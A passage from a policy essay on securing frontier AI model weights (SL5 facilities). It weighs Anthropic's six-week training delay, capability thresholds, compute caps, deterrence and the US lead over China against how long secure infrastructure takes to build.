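If AI that needs SL5 doesn't arrive until 2040, a full-scale site finished in 2030 will be a poor investment. Fist and colleagues propose that any policy should cost little, or bring clear benefits, even if automated AI research and its risks turn out to be unlikely. Pilots easily meet this standard. RAND's larger inference design would cost at most $345 million, about a third of 1 percent of the Paducah budget, and agencies could use it for classified work however AI develops.

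Full-scale sites are harder to start now without slowing AI development. The owner could rent the halls out for ordinary AI work until somebody needs SL5, but letting in unvetted staff and equipment would give a foreign state years to plant devices. The site would therefore need strict control over who and what enters from the first day, even if its networks stayed open. A cheaper compromise is to pay for the studies, pilots and land now, and spend most of the tens of billions only after AI research has sped up further. The main construction would then start later.

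Security on this scale could also concentrate power. Few companies can afford an SL5 site, and a government that owns the sites can influence who trains the best models. *NVIDIA Eyes $250B Guarantee for OpenAI Lease* (Smith, 2026) reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick is already helping decide which AI company receives government-controlled electricity at a federally owned site in Ohio. Fortune found that some companies working with open weights feared customers would turn to "government-approved" closed models.

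Fist and colleagues want to avoid rules that someone could misuse in this way. Publishing the conditions for access before the sites open would help, as would exempting developers who release their weights, since they have no weights to keep secret. Several labs could also share a site, which would give smaller labs access. But Guo and Tomlinson warn that data can leak between customers on shared machines, and a spy who got into a shared site might reach several labs' models at once. Separate enclaves for each lab would reduce that risk but would require more shielding and more vetted staff.

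## Should AI development wait until security is ready?

On 30 November 2026 Dario Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed pretraining of its next frontier model from November to January. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic delays next AI model by at least 6 weeks* reports that the company mainly wanted time to protect the model's weights from theft and to improve its alignment, which means getting the model to act on values that people share. Other people want longer delays, or none, and their proposals depend heavily on when they expect dangerous AI to arrive.

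### What six weeks can buy

Anthropic is continuing smaller research projects, according to Sambad English's *Anthropic postpones next AI model release to focus on safety work*. The company also postponed the general release of some advanced models that hadn't met its standards, and limited internal use of one model during testing. It had already moved dozens of technical employees to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, mostly from the teams that train and run its models. More than 100 others are following, including some senior team leaders, Mathur reports.

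Amodei said that no safety or security incident prompted the delay. Two earlier pauses in 2026, however, were reactions to events. Nolan (2026) reported that Anthropic stopped training unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents came to light in late July, and that OpenAI paused some training for two weeks in August.

If Amodei isn't satisfied with progress on safety and security by January, the delay will continue. This condition doesn't specify a security level, so Anthropic alone decides when progress is good enough.

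RAND allows six to 12 months for reaching SL3, and six weeks is between an eighth and a quarter of that. For a company rated at or just below SL3, six weeks may be enough to close the remaining gaps, for example by moving more work into its new restricted clusters. But published estimates for SL5 are two to five years, and six weeks is only 2 to 6 percent of that. A lab that waited for the hypothetical 42-month project to finish would wait 30 times as long as six weeks.

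The delay also postpones dangerous AI by much less than six weeks. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimates two to three days, and thinks his estimate is only slightly too low. Anthropic's researchers keep improving their methods during the delay, so the training run starts later but with better methods. The security team gains six weeks to prepare for one model, but almost no time to protect algorithmic secrets, and the models Anthropic has already trained stay on its servers.

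Even so, Amodei calls six weeks very substantial, because the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic has also had public shareholders since 19 November, and Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* quotes Amodei saying that holding models back has caused "costly delays". A wait of several years would be far harder to justify to investors.

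### The promise that Anthropic dropped

Anthropic's responsible scaling policy, which contains the ASL standards, used to include a rule that could have required a much longer wait. If a model's abilities got ahead of the safeguards, the company had to pause or delay training. In a talk at the Council on Foreign Relations, Amodei said that the company had to take stricter security measures as its models became more dangerous. In the March 2025 version of the policy, one trigger for new protections was a model that could fully automate the work of an entry-level Anthropic researcher, according to NBC DFW's *Anthropic announces updates on security safeguards for its AI models*.

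The third version of the policy, published in February 2026, removed that requirement. Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses* (2026) reports that Anthropic cited stronger competition and a lack of effective regulation. Jared Kaplan said that Anthropic wouldn't help anyone by stopping training, and that unilateral commitments didn't make sense if competitors were "blazing ahead".

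Nine months later Anthropic unilaterally postponed a training run anyway. This is consistent with Kaplan's reasoning, because a company can choose a short delay when its circumstances allow one, without promising to wait as long as necessary. But a promise would give chip vendors and builders a reason to start work early, because they would know that the lab can't train its next model without better security. Anthropic announced its delay in the month when training was due to begin, which was too late for anyone to plan around it.

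Promises by single companies are fragile, though. Rodriguez (2026) points out in *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* that OpenAI's 2025 safety framework lets it relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without them. If every company had such a rule, they could all end up as careless as the least careful one. Amodei now wants legislation for a similar reason. According to the Greek site InfoCom, he thinks one company backing out of its voluntary commitments would be enough to endanger the public.

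### Limits tied to capability

Amodei wants a law that would stop companies from training or deploying models above certain capability thresholds unless their safety and security had improved to match. In the November essay, he rejects a full pause, arguing that authoritarian states might build advanced AI first, that AI has great benefits, and that companies can build it safely.

Amodei wrote in the September essay that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk if companies spent that time on alignment. A year or two would be long enough to reach SL3 and perhaps SL4, but long enough for SL5 only under the shortest published estimate.

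A threshold causes problems when the required security takes years to build. Suppose the law requires SL5 for any model that can automate AI research, and a lab realises that its next model will qualify. If the lab hasn't started building SL5 security, it must wait two to five years, and the government will come under great pressure to waive the rule. The law would work much better if officials set the threshold years ahead and checked that labs were building the security they would need.

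*Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* (Westover, 2026) criticises a closely related scheme, in which a company must convince outside auditors that a model is safe before continuing. Westover compares this to driving towards a cliff and braking only near the edge, when the brakes may be slower than expected. Thieves could also take a lab's algorithmic advances even if the lab never built a dangerous model. Westover's other main objection is that nobody knows how to show convincingly that a model capable enough to be dangerous is safe. This is less of a problem for security, because inspectors can measure the shielding and try to steal the weights.

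Some critics doubt that Anthropic will support a strong law. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, quoted in Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026), said the only federal bill the company had backed did not try to do what the essay describes. According to The News' *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*, the company's October draft would let a judge block a model only over an imminent threat of more than 50 deaths or severe injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The threat would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Weak security alone probably wouldn't meet that test.

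Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed shared limits about a week before Amodei's second essay. His *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) recommends comparing models by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next token (lower is better). Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* reports that the logarithm of perplexity was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4. OpenAI saw transformative abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics emerge below 0.8. Pachocki expects more to emerge between 0.7 and 0.68, but doesn't know what they will be.

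OpenAI scientist Pachocki has proposed that AI companies agree not to cross a limit, based on perplexity and other measurements, until they reach a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. He thinks AI could drive fundamental advances in training as soon as 2027, and that monitoring might not keep up. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, backs the proposal, according to *OpenAI scientist proposes industry AI limits tied to model intelligence metric* (2026).

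Companies could add a security level to the milestone. A numerical limit would suit security planning, because a lab can track its scores from one model to the next and estimate when it will reach the limit. Builders would then know roughly when the security has to be ready. The estimate could still be badly wrong, because progress can speed up suddenly, as it did for OpenAI's scores in 2026. Later stages of training can also bring out dangerous abilities without the model crossing a perplexity limit, which is presumably why Pachocki wants other measurements too.

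### Pausing before the danger is obvious

The AI Futures Project thinks a year or two is far too short. Lifland writes that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. The US lead over China is much shorter than that, so the slowdown would probably need an international agreement. The group proposes that the United States pause AI research and development as soon as possible, to gain time and to show China that it is serious, and then negotiate. Under this proposal, if talks failed and China seemed determined to race, the United States would resume development as slowly as it could without losing, while trying to slow China down.

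The group has also estimated how much time some milder measures would provide. One is a waiting period after training, during which a significantly more capable model can't help develop its successors. Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days, and Anthropic is trying 14 days. Larsen and Dean (2026) propose another measure in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, a cap on the share of computing power that companies use to make AI more capable.

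| Measure | Estimated delay to automated AI research |
|---|---|
| Postponing one pretraining run by six weeks | 2 to 3 days, for dangerous capabilities in general |
| Waiting period of 14 days | About 2 weeks |
| Waiting period of 60 to 90 days | About 2 months |
| Cap of 15 percent from January 2027 | About a year, for the rapid takeoff that would follow |

These estimates are uncertain, and the ones for waiting periods are generous because they assume that the rule covers every improvement to a model. None of the measures adds the two years that even a fast SL5 programme needs. Larsen and Dean would use the extra year to put a more durable policy in place.

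The cap would have mixed effects on security. In one of Larsen and Dean's examples, the share of computing power devoted to improving AI falls from 64 to 19 percent, and the share serving customers rises from 19 to 51 percent. The extra revenue could pay for security, but serving more customers usually requires keeping the weights on more machines.

A longer pause would need China's cooperation. Semafor's *A new plan emerges for AI apocalypse avoidance* describes the group's Plan A, in which the two countries pause frontier research together for a couple of years. That might be long enough to reach SL5, by Nevo's estimate. The article compares the plan to a fairy tale, though, because it needs so many leaders to set their interests aside. China's government has dismissed the American calls for a slowdown as "fearmongering", but the White House has set up a hotline with China for reporting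 incidents.

Christiano favours an early slowdown that would last until there is enough security and governance to slow down sharply later. Security matters because a lab that slows down after a theft can't make the thief slow down too.

### Continuing without a pause

President Trump rejects a slowdown because it could let China catch up quickly. TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for 'Pacing The Frontier'* quotes him saying that "whoever wins AI, wins" and that the feared harms won't happen. If he is right, there is no reason to wait for better security. But racing preserves the US lead only if China can't steal the models, and Trump's administration has told agencies to help labs protect them.

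Congress could still require some waiting. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Wiblin suggests that lawmakers could make companies fix their weak protection against weight theft before training more powerful models. Members of both parties dislike the idea of China taking American models, so this may be easier to pass than a general slowdown. Overriding a veto takes 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House. The Democrats will have 56 and at least 250, so they would need 11 Republican senators and up to 40 Republican representatives. A bill requiring SL3 might get that support, but one requiring SL5 would amount to a pause of several years.

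Aschenbrenner proposed a state-run effort in *The Project*, another part of *Situational Awareness*. He expected the US government to take charge of building AGI by 2027 or 2028, perhaps through contracts like those it has with defence companies. A few hundred researchers would move to a secure site. He thought private companies couldn't protect their secrets from China without the government's help, and that a secure lead would give the United States time to make its AI safe.

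Even a state-run project would need time for construction, and Nevo's estimate of two to three years already assumes a determined government effort. A project that began in January 2027 would reach SL5 in 2029 at the earliest, a year or two after Aschenbrenner expected such a project to be running. It could use SL4 in the meantime, or delay its most dangerous training until the site was ready.

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang take a very different approach in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). They argue that if a country seems close to dominating others through AI, rival states will sabotage its AI projects, by means ranging from covert cyberattacks on training runs to missile strikes on data centres. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with nuclear deterrence, and think it could deter every state from recklessly pursuing superintelligence. They also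 want to keep advanced AI away from terrorists, so labs would still need to protect their model weights.

Deterrence needs little new construction, which makes it attractive if SL5 is many years away. But it conflicts with SL5 to some extent, because a state that can't spy on or hack a rival's project may assume the worst, and its remaining options are more violent. Deterrence also requires each side to notice a dangerous project in time. That would be hard if automated research gave one lab a decisive advantage within a few months, especially if the advantage came from better methods rather than a new building that satellites can see.

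### Would waiting give up the lead?

The main objection to waiting is that it uses up the lead that security is supposed to protect. Amodei says the leading US companies are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of the major Chinese ones. If American labs stopped development entirely until they reached SL5, China could overtake them long before then.

But China might not keep up its present pace. Chinese labs save effort by following American ones, according to ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* They distill American models and use methods that American labs have already proved. ChinaTalk estimates that without this help they would be 13 to 14 months behind instead of six to seven. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) adds that slower American progress would also leave Chinese companies with worse models and algorithms to steal.

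ChinaTalk concludes that limits on computing power or on automated research would reduce the United States' lead but probably not eliminate it, while longer delays before release might preserve or even widen it. But release delays don't give security teams more time, because the date by which security is needed comes before release.

This reply works for a wait of several months, but not several years. Chinese labs could keep learning from American models that are already public, so they might match those models within six or seven months and then progress more slowly. Even if they took 14 months to catch up, that would be too little time to reach SL5, though it might be enough for SL3 and perhaps much of SL4.

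The chance of theft also matters, because a lab that races ahead with weak security may lose its lead anyway. Suppose a lab is seven months ahead, a theft would erase its whole lead, and each month of waiting costs half a month of lead because rivals slow down too. (These are invented numbers.)

| Choice | Lead if nobody steals the model | Chance of theft | Average lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race ahead | 7 months | 29% | 5 months |
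| Wait six weeks | 6.25 months | 20% | 5 months |
| Wait a year | 1 month | 0% | 1 month |

Waiting six weeks would break even by cutting the chance of theft from 29 to 20 percent. Waiting a year would be worth it only if the chance of theft without waiting were above 86 percent. A long wait is therefore hard to justify by its effect on the lead alone, without other benefits such as preventing sabotage, keeping a dangerous model from spreading or gaining time to make AI safe.

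A company that waits alone also has to worry about American competitors. If the lab with the best security stops, the most capable model may soon belong to a lab with worse security. The blogger Scott Alexander argues more broadly that stopping alone reduces the chance of a good outcome if no global agreement follows. In *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, thezvi replies that people building something that might kill everyone need a very good reason not to stop. Laws and shared limits avoid much of this dispute because they apply to competitors too.

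The United States could also lengthen its lead by slowing China directly. InfoCom reports that Amodei wants to block shipments of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, cut off Chinese access to data centres elsewhere, and do more to prevent distillation. thezvi thinks the American lead is already larger than Amodei suggests, and that the United States has time to take reasonable precautions.

### Four combinations of dates

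The right policy depends on when SL5 is needed and how long it takes to build. In the table's scenarios, work on SL5 begins in January 2027 and takes either two or five years, and AI that needs SL5 arrives in either January 2028 or January 2034.

| AI timeline and lead time | When SL5 is ready | Policy this favours |
|---|---|---|
| Short timeline, short lead time | One year late | A government-led security sprint and a slowdown of about a year |
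| Short timeline, long lead time | Four years late | An international agreement, or partial security and deterrence if talks fail |
| Long timeline, short lead time | Five years early | No slowdown, and a legal threshold set well in advance |
| Long timeline, long lead time | Two years early | No slowdown, but construction has to start by January 2029 |

Waiting is most useful if AGI timelines and construction times are both short. A cap on computing power for AI research might delay the need for secure infrastructure by about the year required, and the American lead in AI might just survive. But a two-year build time probably depends on heavy government involvement, so this case needs something close to a state-run project as well as a slowdown. Without that project, a legal threshold would leave labs waiting for secure facilities that nobody had started building.

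If AGI arrives soon and secure infrastructure takes a long time to build, no American slowdown could plausibly last until the infrastructure is ready. Even a joint pause with China of a couple of years would cover only half the four-year gap. If China refused to cooperate, Trump's argument for keeping the lead would be at its strongest, but the models would also be exposed for longest. Labs would do better to reach SL4 quickly than to put all their effort into an SL5 site that would open four years too late.

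If AGI is far off, an immediate pause looks like a mistake. In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) calls it a blunder to halt AI progress and then resume it later in a worse position. Leicht prefers pacing, in which governments speed up or slow down development depending on how well security and institutions are keeping up. If SL5 security also takes little time to build, a lab could start work on it as late as January 2032 and still finish on time.

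If AGI is far off and secure infrastructure takes a long time to build, companies could easily start too late. Nothing alarming would happen in 2027 or 2028, so they could postpone construction without obvious harm. A lab that waited until January 2031 to start would finish two years late. In this case, government pilots and binding construction deadlines would help more than a rule that takes effect only when a dangerous model appears.

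Starting the slow security work now helps in three of the four cases and costs little in the fourth if it is limited to studies, pilots and land. A pause is riskier because it helps only if the timeline is short. It must also let builders and chip designers keep working, because a pause doesn't shorten the gap if security work stops along with AI research.

If dangerous AI arrives before 2030, the choice between a one-year slowdown and a much longer agreement depends mainly on how long secure infrastructure takes to build, which is easier to investigate than the future of AI. A feasibility study could show whether existing chips are good enough for an isolated training site. If they are, a domestic slowdown might provide much of the extra time needed. If labs must wait for new chips, negotiators need to start work on the longer agreement well before dangerous models exist.
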